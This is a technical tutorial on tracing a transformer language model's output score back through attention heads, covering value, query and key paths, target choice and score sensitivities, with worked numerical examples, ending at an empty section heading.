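# Tracing a Language Model's Output Back Through Attention: The Value, Query and Key Paths

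## What it means to trace an output back through attention

A language model writes text one piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and entries with high scores are likely to come next. Attribution means dividing one of those scores among the words of the prompt or the internal parts of the model that produced it. Attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another, complicate this division because a head affects the output through both the content it copies and the positions it copies from.

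Given the prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", a capable model continues with "Alice". The word "to" doesn't identify that name by itself, so attention has to bring the information to the last position from earlier ones. Tracing the output back means starting from the score of "Alice" and working out which heads moved this information, what they copied, and why they copied from "Alice" rather than from "Bob".

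### The residual stream and the final score

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a vector called its embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test model, this vector has 768 entries. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers, which each contain several heads working in parallel, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream does no processing of its own, and at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

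To score a candidate next word, the model takes the stream at the last position after the last layer and computes its dot product with a vector belonging to that word, the unembedding vector. The result is the word's logit. A softmax over all the logits (exponentiate each, then divide by the total) turns them into probabilities. With activations as row vectors x and the target direction as a column t, the dot product is simply x t, and it distributes over the sum:

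```
logit = x t = (embedding) t + Σ (head output) t + Σ (MLP output) t
```

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit, which travels through the residual stream without passing through later components. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists this as direct logit attribution, and it takes very little computation.

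Models rescale the residual stream before each layer and again before the final dot product. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the output doesn't split into a simple sum of separate contributions. The usual fix is to hold the factor at the value it had on the prompt being studied, which makes the rescaling linear, plus a constant in some models.

The larger problem with direct attribution is that it misses heads that affect the output mainly through later layers. A head in layer 2 may add something that contributes almost nothing to the final dot product but that a head in layer 9 depends on. Direct attribution then gives the layer 2 head almost no credit, even if the answer depends heavily on it. Tracing back through the later layers can find such heads.

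### Inside one attention head

A head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, and the fourth turns the head's result back into a vector the size of the stream. Let i be the attending position, j an attended one, x the (rescaled) stream, and d_h the number of entries in a query or key:

```
q_i  = x_i W_Q        k_j = x_j W_K        v_j = x_j W_V
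s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_h
a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)
head output at i = Σ_j a_ij v_j W_O
```

The attention score s_ij measures how well the query at i matches the key at j. The softmax converts the scores at position i into attention weights a_ij, which are positive and sum to one. In the models discussed here, j and m run only over positions up to and including i, because later words aren't available when the model predicts the next one. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, and W_O maps the result into the residual stream.

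For example, suppose a head at the last position gives a score of 2 to "Alice" and 0 to "Bob", and ignore all other tokens. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose also that, at full weight, the content copied from "Alice" would add 3 to the logit of "Alice", and the content copied from "Bob" would add 1 to the same logit. The head then adds about 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76 to that logit.

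The output of an attention layer is the sum of separate outputs from its heads. Textbook descriptions obscure this by stacking the heads' results side by side and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and add up the heads' separate outputs, which gives the same answer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so attention makes 144 separate additions to its residual stream, and each can be credited separately.

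### What a head copied, and why it attended there

In the invented example, equal scores would have given weights of one half each, and the head would have added 2. The remaining 0.76 comes from the head attending mostly to the more useful position. Any explanation of a head's effect therefore has to cover both what the head copied and why it attended there.

W_V and W_O determine what the head copies from a position it attends to, and W_Q and W_K determine where it attends. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes these pairs as two circuits, a query-key circuit that determines where information should flow from and an output-value circuit that fetches it. Elhage and colleagues justify analyzing the circuits separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention weight, and then run it again with those weights held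 fixed. If the model has only attention layers and the rescaling is ignored, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, which makes them easy to break into parts. With attention frozen in this way, we can fully explain what the heads copy, but not why they attend where they do.

That omission matters a great deal on the Alice and Bob prompt, where both names are present. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that the heads in GPT-2 small that deliver the answer copy nearly any name they attend to, so the attention weights account for most of the difference between the right answer and the wrong one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the reason for each head's attention as a crucial part of finding a circuit (the subset of components that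 together perform a task). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for explaining the attention patterns themselves.

### Forward tracing and backward tracing

There are two directions in which to follow a component's influence through later layers.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works forward through the model. It splits the residual stream into pieces that sum to it, for instance one per prompt token or one per head. It then passes each piece through the remaining layers, with attention weights and MLP activations held at their recorded values, and takes the dot product of the result with the target word's output vector. These scores sum exactly to the logit. The method needs one run per piece, or one per batch of pieces if memory allows, and splitting by neuron produces many pieces in a model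 with thousands of neurons in every MLP layer.

Backward tracing begins at the other end. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, run the model once, store its activations, and then carry the target direction down through the layers. At each layer and position this produces an effective target, a vector whose dot product with any activation found there gives that activation's credit. The saving comes from nothing deeper than the freedom to move brackets in a matrix product. If A and B are the matrices of two frozen layers and c is some component's output, then

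```
(c A B) t = c (A B t)
```

Evaluating the left side requires passing each c through A and B separately, whereas the right side requires computing A B t only once and then taking one dot product per component.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues timed their backward method at 129 seconds on SQuAD v2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset with long prompts, against 5,452 seconds for DePass. On Known 1000, a set of short factual prompts, the backward method took 5 seconds and DePass took 15. The speed advantage is large when there are many components to score and modest otherwise. The two methods don't do quite the same work, since the backward method also passes through queries and keys, which DePass freezes. Forward tracing makes it easier to test many target words, because a piece that has reached the last layer is a whole vector that can be compared with any number of them,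 whereas an effective target applies only to the target it came from. Forward tracing therefore takes less computation for two or three components and fifty candidate words.

When credits include indirect effects, adding them across layers can count the same contribution twice. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that, for a closely related gradient method, the credits of heads in the same layer can be added, but those of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 cannot, because part of the later head's contribution may be the earlier head's contribution passing through it.

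### Carrying back is a transpose

Jantsch and colleagues write the effective target as f⁻¹(t), the inverse of the downstream layers applied to the target, and call their layer rules linearised inverse transformations. Taken literally, this is wrong, and implementing it would give wrong credits. The derivations in their appendix are gradients, and a gradient passing back through a matrix is multiplied by the matrix's transpose, not its inverse.

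Suppose a layer doubles the first entry of its input and leaves the second alone, so that (3, 5) becomes (6, 5), and the target is (1, 1). The quantity to explain is the dot product of the layer's output with the target, 6 + 5 = 11. The effective target at the layer's input is (2, 1), because the layer doubles the first entry, and it gives the same total, 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. Applying the inverse of the layer to the target would instead halve its first entry, giving (0.5, 1) and a total of 6.5. In symbols, (x W) t = x (W t), so the new target is W t, which in row form is the old target multiplied by the transpose of W.

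An attention head has no inverse, though its transpose is always available. Each head in GPT-2 small reduces 768 entries to 64 before W_O expands them again, and no operation can restore the discarded information. In *Deep learning for pedestrians*, Boué (2025) derives the backward pass of a head by hand and finds three signals, multiplied by the transposes of W_V, W_Q and W_K respectively, which add together at the head's input.

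All of this assumes that the layer is linear. Real layers are not, so a "linearised" layer is one that has been replaced by a linear function. One method freezes the layer's nonlinear parts at their recorded values, which reproduces its output on the prompt exactly. The other uses the layer's local slope on the prompt, which describes the effect of small changes, so credits computed from slopes may not add up to the logit.

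### Three ways for one head to feed another

The three returning signals correspond to three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues call it V-composition when the output enters the later head through W_V, Q-composition when it enters through W_Q, and K-composition when it enters through W_K.

V-composition is the simplest of the three. Two heads that each copy something act together as a single "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose copying matrix is the product of their copying matrices. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to anything this simple, because the earlier head's output changes where the later head attends.

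The standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in a text and "Mr" has just come up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and copies it. It can do this because a head in a previous layer has added information to the residual stream at "Dursley" that the preceding token was "Mr". The induction head's key picks up that information, which is called K-composition, and the query from the current "Mr" matches it. A trace with frozen attention attributes the output to the content of "Dursley" and none of it to the earlier head's role in producing the match.

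Backward methods that go beyond frozen attention use this three-way division. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) divide the credit arriving at a head among key, query and value branches, and identify these with the three kinds of composition. Jantsch and colleagues likewise use value, query and key paths. The value path leads through the copied content to the attended positions. The key path leads to the same positions through the attention scores, and the query path leads to the attending position.

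### Testing the credits

A credit describes the arithmetic of an actual run. It does not establish whether the model would have failed without the component. Chen and colleagues found that components in the first layer of GPT-2 small receive high credit whether or not the prompt contains the task being studied. Researchers therefore check credits by intervening on the model.

The crudest way to intervene is ablation, which means removing a component's output and measuring the change. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later layers may rely on a component's average output as if it were a constant, and they found the results noisy. They instead replaced outputs with an average over comparable prompts, which removes only the information that varies between prompts.

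Activation patching is more targeted. It replaces a component's activation with the value it has on another prompt and measures the change in output. Nanda's example pairs "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version in which Mary gives the bag, which changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". Running the second prompt with one activation taken from the first shows whether that activation is enough to change the answer back to "Mary". Because the prompts differ only in who gives the bag, the test isolates the effect of that detail and does not measure anything the prompts share, such as whatever makes the model expect a name. Each patch requires its own forward pass.

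Both prompts, like the one about Alice and Bob, are instances of indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing such sentences with the name that occurs only once. The right answer and the likely wrong one are both single tokens in the prompt, so performance is easy to measure as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other. Over more than 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They attributed most of the behaviour to 26 heads, so IOI is one of the few tasks where researchers can check a new tracing method against a roughly known answer.

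For tasks without one, Jantsch and colleagues score a whole ranking at once. Disruption is the target probability that remains when they set the top-ranked parts to zero, so lower is better. Recovery is the probability that remains when they set everything else to zero, so higher is better. They average each over a range of cut-offs, as the area under a curve, and call recovery minus disruption the total. When ranking the prompt tokens of Known 1000 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method scored 5.79 on disruption and 33.88 on recovery, for a total of 28.09, compared with 8.56 for a random ranking. Hong and colleagues use closely related tests called comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but report the change in probability instead of what remains, so the preferred directions are reversed.

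Recovery is measured as a percentage of the original probability and can exceed 100. When the same authors ranked heads and neurons instead of tokens, recovery on Known 1000 reached 123.50, because some components lower the probability of the correct answer and removing them raises it. A high recovery score can therefore mean that a method has found the components that produce the answer, ranked the opposing ones last, or done some of both.

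## Choosing a target and carrying it through the value path

A trace explains whatever quantity its target direction measures, so the choice of target limits what the credits can mean. Write r_A for the unembedding vector of "Alice", r_B for that of "Bob", and r̄ for the average unembedding vector over the whole vocabulary. The usual targets for explaining a word are

```
single logit                      t = r_A
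logit minus the vocabulary mean   t = r_A − r̄
logit difference                  t = r_A − r_B
```

A target can also lie inside the model, at a learned feature or at the input of another head.

### Targets for a word

The size of a single logit isn't meaningful on its own because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A head that adds 5 to all 50,257 logits in GPT-2 small therefore has no effect on the prediction, but a trace from r_A gives it a credit of 5.

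In GPT-2, where raw logits are around −100, this can ruin the result. Chen and colleagues tested AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method, which passes an output score backward by fixed rules meant to conserve it. When they started from the raw logit, AttnLRP mostly divided up the arbitrary offset. The credits summed to a negative number on 99.5% of examples. The token ranking passed a removal test on only 6%, while a random ranking would pass on about half, so the ranking was nearly reversed. When they subtracted the vocabulary mean, AttnLRP passed on 99% of sentences.

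Subtracting the mean removes any shift common to all logits, but it barely accounts for a change in one rival's logit. Suppose a head lowers the logit of "Bob" by 2 and leaves every other logit alone, which makes "Alice" more likely. The head scores 0 with the target r_A, 2/50,257 (about 0.00004) with r_A − r̄, and 2 with r_A − r_B. Chen and colleagues describe the centred target as measuring how much a component raises the word's probability, which is correct for shifts of the whole vocabulary but not for this head.

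Jantsch and colleagues use the single logit and acknowledge the gap. When they restored components in ranked order on the IOI task, the probability of the right name rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as opposing components were restored. They attribute this curve partly to approximation errors and partly to the logit target, which ignores gains from lowering competing words. Their example of a missed mechanism is the negative name mover heads of GPT-2 small, which, according to Wang and colleagues, lower the score of whichever name they attend to. That example doesn't quite fit, because a trace from r_A gives such a head negative credit when it attends to "Alice". The trace gives no credit to the heads that lower "Bob".

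For tasks with an obvious rival answer, the logit difference is usually the better target. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that it is mostly linear in the residual stream and cancels whatever raises both answers equally. This means that a head that makes the model expect a name of some kind, and so raises both logits equally, gets no credit. A credit of 2 also doesn't show whether the head raised "Alice" or lowered "Bob", but tracing r_A and r_B separately does. With attention frozen, credits depend linearly on the target, so subtracting the r_B credits from the r_A credits gives the credits for the logit difference.

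When a task has several competing answers, the target can average over them. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, takes the logit of the correct count minus the mean logit of the two likeliest wrong ones. A negative value means that the model favors the wrong answers on average. For prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any later year is valid, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average unembedding vector of the invalid endings from that of the valid ones. Both targets are single directions, so the rest of the procedure stays the same.

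### Why not the probability itself?

The probability responds to rivals automatically, but it brings in the final softmax. If p_A is the probability of "Alice", the gradients at the final dot product are

```
gradient of log p_A = r_A − Σ_w p_w r_w = (1 − p_A) (r_A − r_rivals)
gradient of p_A     = p_A (1 − p_A) (r_A − r_rivals)
```

where r_rivals is the average unembedding vector of all the other words, weighted by their probabilities. The last bracket is a logit difference against every rival at once, which is what we would want. The trouble is the factor 1 − p_A. When the model gives "Alice" a probability of 0.99, this factor shrinks the target to a hundredth of its size, and it vanishes as the model approaches certainty.

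Jantsch and colleagues give this as one reason for stopping at the logits. The other is that any error in linearising the final softmax passes into the whole network, because no residual connection bypasses the softmax. They mention but have not tested a possible remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant so that the model looks less confident.

On a single prompt, the vanishing factor shrinks every credit by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change if the backward pass is linear in the target. The factor matters more when we average credits over many prompts, because the most confident predictions then get the least weight.

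The choice between these scores can still change the ranking of prompt tokens considerably. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used three different scores to explain the same words generated by OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions. The rank correlation between the resulting prompt-token rankings was 0.57 for the logit and log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and probability, and 0.47 for the log-probability and probability, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

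That last figure is surprising because the two gradients differ only by the factor p_A at any one input. The cause is probably the attribution method, Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over inputs ranging from blank embeddings to the real prompt. Because p_A varies across these inputs, it weights their gradients differently. A single backward pass on the real prompt would rank the tokens identically for both scores, though not for the raw logit.

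### Targets inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few active directions, called features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector. The dot product of this vector with the residual stream is the feature's input, and the feature is active if this input exceeds a threshold.

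Taking the encoder vector as the target shows where a feature's input came from. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) carries this vector back through a head's output and value matrices, producing a new vector to compare with earlier activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) computes the credit for one earlier token and one head as the attention weight times the dot product of the carried-back vector and the residual stream at that token. Such a trace can show why a "personal pronoun" feature received a large input, but not whether the feature had any effect on the answer.

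The same limit applies to rerooting, Chen and colleagues' term for starting a trace from another head. For example, they can start at a head that delivers the name in the IOI task and separately rank the earlier heads that feed its queries, keys or values. Rerooting also finds inputs for a head that contributes nothing to the answer on this prompt, so it is most useful after a trace from the output has found a head worth explaining.

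### The value path

At the top of the model, the target sits at the last position and is zero everywhere else. Further down there is a target t_i at each position i, so what a head contributes to the quantity being explained is the sum of its outputs times their targets. With attention frozen, the weights a_ij are constants and the head is linear in the stream. Regrouping the sum by attended token gives

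```
Σ_i (head output at i) t_i = Σ_i Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O t_i
                           = Σ_j x_j [ Σ_i a_ij W_V W_O t_i ]
```

The bracket is the effective target that reaches token j through this head:

```
value-path target at j = Σ_{i ≥ j} a_ij W_V W_O t_i
```

The sum runs over i ≥ j because only position j and later ones can attend to j. The residual stream also carries each position's content past the attention layer unchanged, so t_j itself passes down, and the contributions from all the heads add to it. (Methods that also follow queries and keys multiply the value path by a path weight before adding.)

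Once the trace has gone back through one attention layer, each position has its own target. At the top layer only the last position has a nonzero target, so the sum has one term. Below it, every position that some head attended to has a target, and these targets differ because different heads attended there with different weights. In their appendix, Jantsch and colleagues write the formula with a single t for all attending positions. Taken literally, this formula would explain the "Alice" score summed over every position in the prompt, and would attribute part of that sum to content that never reached the final prediction. But their overview describes an effective target at each position, so the formula is best read as shorthand for the version with t_i.

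Suppose the last position attends to token 5 with weight 0.6, and in the layer below, token 5 attends to token 2 with weight 0.5. Along this chain, the target passes through both heads' matrices and reaches token 2 scaled by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole frozen computation as a sum over such chains, where each step is either a head or the residual connection.

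The number of chains grows exponentially with depth, as Kamath and colleagues point out, but the backward pass adds them together layer by layer without listing them. The final credit therefore doesn't show which chain of heads carried it. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer, so that only one layer of heads lies between neighbouring features. Each head's share is then its attention weight times the match between the two features through the head's value and output matrices.

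### Folding in the scaling factor

The vector x_j in these formulas is the rescaled stream. Call the stream before rescaling h_j. In Llama models the two are related by

```
x_j = (h_j / σ_j) ⊙ γ
```

where σ_j is the root-mean-square of the entries of h_j, γ is a learned vector, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If we hold σ_j at its recorded value, the rescaling becomes part of the weights:

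```
x_j W_V = h_j W̃_V,   where W̃_V = diag(γ) W_V / σ_j
```

Jantsch and colleagues call these effective weights. Because σ_j differs between positions, the matrix does too, and the value path must use the factor for the attended position j. In practice it is easier to compute the target for x_j and then multiply it entry by entry by γ/σ_j. The same step applies at the top of the model, where r_A becomes r_A ⊙ γ/σ with the last position's σ. GPT-2's rescaling also subtracts the mean of the stream's entries from each entry. This is linear too, so after multiplying the target by γ/σ, we subtract the mean of the result.

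Holding σ fixed can give credit to a component that makes no difference. Suppose a component's output equals the sum of everything else in the stream at that position. Adding it doubles both the stream and σ, so the rescaled vector is the same as it would be without the component. The trace still gives the component half the credit. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed scaling factors are why perturbations in their frozen model differ so much in size from the same perturbations in the real one, even though the directions of the effects are well correlated.

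### A worked example

For example, position i might attend to three tokens with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With an attention weight of 1, token j's value would add u_j = v_j W_O t_i along the target. In this example, the three amounts are 2, −1 and 0.

| Token | Attention weight a_ij | Value along the target u_j | Credit a_ij u_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

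The three credits sum exactly to the head's total along the target, S_i = Σ_j a_ij u_j = 1.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.9.

The attention weights alone would be a poor guide here, since token 2 receives 30% of the attention but works against the target, and token 3 receives some attention but contributes nothing. In real models, the opening token of the text is an extreme case of token 3. Many heads give it much of their attention, though its value adds almost nothing to their output. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a head's credit among tokens on 50 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. Dividing by attention weight alone ranked the opening token first on 32% of the prompts. When they also accounted for how much each token's value contributed to the head's output, the opening token never ranked first.

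### Direct logit attribution

If i is the last position and t_i is the target for the output word, the table above gives direct logit attribution, split by attended token. This is the simplest use of a target because it never carries the target below the head being scored. The pseudocode in *Who is In Charge?* (2025) multiplies the word's unembedding vector by each head's W_O once, takes the dot product of the result with every stored value vector, and multiplies by the attention weights. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums the same kind of terms over two spans of the prompt to compare their contributions to the next word when a model violates the intended priority among instructions.

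These credits belong to positions, though they are easy to mistake for credits to words. By a late layer, the stream at "Bob" may contain information that earlier heads moved there from "Alice", and direct attribution credits all of it to the position of "Bob". To credit the words themselves, we have to carry the target down to the embeddings.

Direct attribution also leaves out effects that pass through later layers, and Ameisen and colleagues measured how much this matters for transcoder features. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and recorded how much the model's output distribution changed. Scores that included multi-step paths predicted these changes best, followed by direct attribution, which did better than a feature's activation alone. The test didn't cover attention heads, though the same probably holds for those in early layers.

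### Why attribution graphs froze attention

Ameisen and colleagues developed their method to draw attribution graphs, whose nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate output words. Each edge measures how much one node directly adds to another. They replaced the MLP layers with transcoder features and froze the attention weights and scaling factors, which made the interactions between features linear. Each feature's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Each edge from a feature equals that feature's activation times a weight that is constant for a given prompt.

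The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes all the edges into a node with one backward pass. It also accepts a logit difference as the target and handles models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Without freezing, this weight would not be constant. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so the effect of a feature at "Alice" depends on the query. Because of the softmax, it also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

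However, these graphs don't show why information moved. When Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Sally" after a second "Aunt", the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but not to the "Aunt" before it, just as a frozen trace would miss the role of "Mr" in the "Dursley" example. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to option B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

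Low credit on the value path is therefore weak evidence that a token is unimportant. For example, a small 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", yet the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

The worked example shows how large the omission can be. Token 2 has a credit of −0.3, and setting its value vector to zero raises the head's total by 0.3, from 0.9 to 1.2. If the head couldn't attend to token 2, the softmax would instead divide the freed weight between the other two tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Token 1 would then have a weight of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and the total would rise to 1.71.

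## Carrying the target through the attention scores to queries and keys

The value path treats the attention weights as constants, so it can't explain why blocking attention to token 2 raises the total. To give credit for where a head attends, we must carry the target back through the softmax to the attention scores, and then through the dot product to the queries and keys. This step uses local slopes, so the results describe small changes around the recorded run.

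### The score sensitivity

For one attending position i, we want to know how the head's total along the target, S_i = Σ_k a_ik u_k, changes when a single score s_ij changes and the values stay the same.

Every attention weight at position i depends on s_ij, because all of them have the same denominator, Z_i = Σ_m exp(s_im). The quotient rule gives

```
∂a_ij/∂s_ij = [exp(s_ij) Z_i − exp(s_ij)²] / Z_i²  =  a_ij (1 − a_ij)
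∂a_ik/∂s_ij = −exp(s_ik) exp(s_ij) / Z_i²          =  −a_ik a_ij        for k ≠ j
```

Raising one score therefore increases that token's weight and takes the increase from the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Multiplying each change by the matching u and adding gives

```
∂S_i/∂s_ij = a_ij (1 − a_ij) u_j − Σ_{k≠j} a_ik a_ij u_k
           = a_ij u_j − a_ij Σ_k a_ik u_k
           = a_ij (u_j − S_i)
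           = d_ij
```

This is the score sensitivity. A small change in a score affects the target only if the score's token already gets attention and that token's value differs, along the target, from the head's average.

Jantsch and colleagues derive the same expression, and any program that trains a transformer computes it. *TurboPairFormer* (2026), a paper on faster attention code for training protein-folding models, notes that S_i equals the dot product of the head's output at i with the incoming target. We can therefore compute S_i from the stored output before looping over the keys.

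A token's score sensitivity can have the opposite sign to its value credit, because it depends on how the token compares with the average. In the invented Alice and Bob example, the head added 2.76 to the logit. "Bob" had a weight of 0.12 and would add 1 at full weight, so its value credit is 0.12. Its score sensitivity is 0.12 × (1 − 2.76), or about −0.21, because raising its score takes attention away from "Alice", which would add more at full weight.

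The opening token of a text is a more extreme case. It often receives much of a head's attention, while its value adds almost nothing. Suppose its weight is 0.8, its value along the target is 0, and the values of the remaining tokens average 3. The head's total is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The opening token's value credit is 0, but its sensitivity is 0.8 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.48, so slightly lowering its score would noticeably raise the total.

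### Each row sums to zero

Adding the sensitivities at one attending position gives

```
Σ_j d_ij = Σ_j a_ij u_j − S_i Σ_j a_ij = S_i − S_i = 0
```

Boué proves the same constraint for training gradients and traces it to the attention weights summing to one. Raising all the scores at position i by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, so the effects of the individual scores must sum to zero.

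Checking that each row sums to zero is a good test of an implementation. If a row's sum is far from zero, the most likely mistakes are an average taken over the wrong tokens or a target from the wrong position. As on the value path, u_j must use t_i, the target at the attending position. The first position in a text can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so its row has a single sensitivity, which must be zero. It therefore never has a query path, but it can still have a key path because later positions attend to it.

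### The worked example, with scores

The weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the worked example could come from attention scores of ln 6, ln 3 and 0, whose exponentials are 6, 3 and 1. With S_i = 0.9, the sensitivities are

| Token | Score s_ij | Weight a_ij | Value along the target u_j | u_j − S_i | Sensitivity d_ij |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.3 | −1 | −1.9 | −0.57 |
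| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.09 |

The sensitivities sum to zero, as they should. Token 3 had no credit on the value path but has a small negative sensitivity here, because attending to it uses weight that would contribute 0.9 on average elsewhere.

We can check the first row by raising token 1's score by 0.1. Its exponential grows from 6 to 6.63, and the weights become about 0.624, 0.282 and 0.094. The total rises by 0.065 to 0.965, close to the predicted increase of 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.066.

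For a change in just one score, we can work out the exact effect at any size. Raising s_ij by δ multiplies that token's exponential by e^δ, and a little algebra gives

```
change in S_i = d_ij (e^δ − 1) / (1 + a_ij (e^δ − 1))
```

Raising token 1's score by 1 adds 0.56 to the total, less than the predicted 0.66. Blocking a token sets its score to minus infinity, and the formula becomes −d_ij / (1 − a_ij). For token 2 this is 0.57/0.7, or 0.81, which matches the rise from 0.9 to 1.71. The fraction multiplying d_ij always has the same sign as δ, so the sensitivity gives the right direction for any change to a single score, however large. The size it predicts is less reliable. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the sensitivities can be close to zero even though blocking that token would change the output a great deal.

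That guarantee about direction doesn't extend to changes in a query or key, which can change scores nonlinearly or change many at once. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) gives an example with two keys, whose values are 1 and 0, where rotating a vector by an angle θ produces scores of sin θ and 0. The slope at θ = 0 predicts that the output will change by θ/4, but the true change is sigmoid(sin θ) − 1/2. At 0.1 radians, both are about 0.025. At 1 radian, the prediction is 0.25 and the true change is 0.20. After half a turn, the score is back at 0 and the output is unchanged, but the slope predicts a rise of 0.79.

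### From scores to queries and keys

If we hold the key fixed, the score s_ij = (q_i · k_j)/√d_h is linear in the query, with slope k_j/√d_h. If we hold the query fixed, the slope with respect to the key is q_i/√d_h. The chain rule multiplies each slope by the score's sensitivity and adds up every score that the query or key affects:

```
target for the query at i = Σ_{j ≤ i} d_ij k_j / √d_h
target for the key at j   = Σ_{i ≥ j} d_ij q_i / √d_h
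```

A query is used in all the scores at its own position, so its target is a weighted sum of the keys it was compared with. A key is used in one score at its own position and one at each later position that can attend to it, so its target is a weighted sum of the queries at those positions.

The query's target points toward the keys of tokens whose values are above average along the target and away from the keys of those below average. Since the sensitivities sum to zero, anything all the keys share cancels. An earlier component therefore gets query credit only if its output helps distinguish the attended tokens from each other.

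Writing the targets as columns, as before, we carry them back to the residual stream by multiplying by W_Q and W_K:

```
query-path target at i = W_Q [ Σ_{j ≤ i} d_ij k_jᵀ ] / √d_h
key-path target at j   = W_K [ Σ_{i ≥ j} d_ij q_iᵀ ] / √d_h
```

Boué obtains these expressions in the backward pass by splitting the signal at the product of queries and keys. Both are targets for the rescaled stream. To get targets for the stream itself, we multiply them entry by entry by γ/σ, using the scaling factor of position i for the query path and of position j for the key path. We then add the query-path target to the effective target at the attending position. At the attended position, we add the key-path and value-path targets for that token, each multiplied by its path weight.

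At the top attention layer, only the last position has a nonzero target, so only its row of sensitivities is nonzero. Each key-path target in a head then has a single term, and all of them are multiples of the same vector, W_K applied to the last query. The targets therefore pick out the same feature at every token and differ only in how much that feature would raise or lower the output being traced.

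### Queries and keys in the worked example

Give the attending position the query (1, 1) and the three tokens the keys (ln 6, 0), (0, ln 3) and (0, 0). With a scale factor of 1 in place of 1/√d_h, these produce the scores in the table. The query's target is

```
0.66 (ln 6, 0) − 0.57 (0, ln 3) − 0.09 (0, 0) = (1.18, −0.63)
```

The first entry of the query matches token 1, which helps, and the second matches token 2, which hurts. Each token's key target is its sensitivity times the query, which gives (0.66, 0.66), (−0.57, −0.57) and (−0.09, −0.09).

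Suppose one earlier head wrote the first entry of this query and another wrote the second, contributing (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their credits are 1.18 and −0.63. Without the first head's contribution, the scores would be 0, ln 3 and 0, and the total would fall from 0.9 to −0.2, a loss of 1.10. Without the second's, the total would rise to 1.375, a gain of 0.475 compared with the 0.63 expected from its credit. Removing both would make the three scores equal and reduce the total to 0.33, a loss of 0.57, close to the combined credit of 0.56. The credits have the right ranking and signs, but their sizes are only approximate.

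The key credits are 1.18 for token 1, −0.63 for token 2 and 0 for token 3, and they also sum to 0.56. The totals match because the query and key paths both account for the same attention scores, and each score contains one query and one key. Multiplying a query by its target gives Σ_j d_ij s_ij, and multiplying the keys by their targets gives the same sum.

Token 3 has a sensitivity of −0.09 but gets no key credit, because its key is zero and so contributes nothing to the score. Key credit depends on the key itself as well as on the sensitivity, which measures how the target would change if the score changed.

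### Rotary position embeddings

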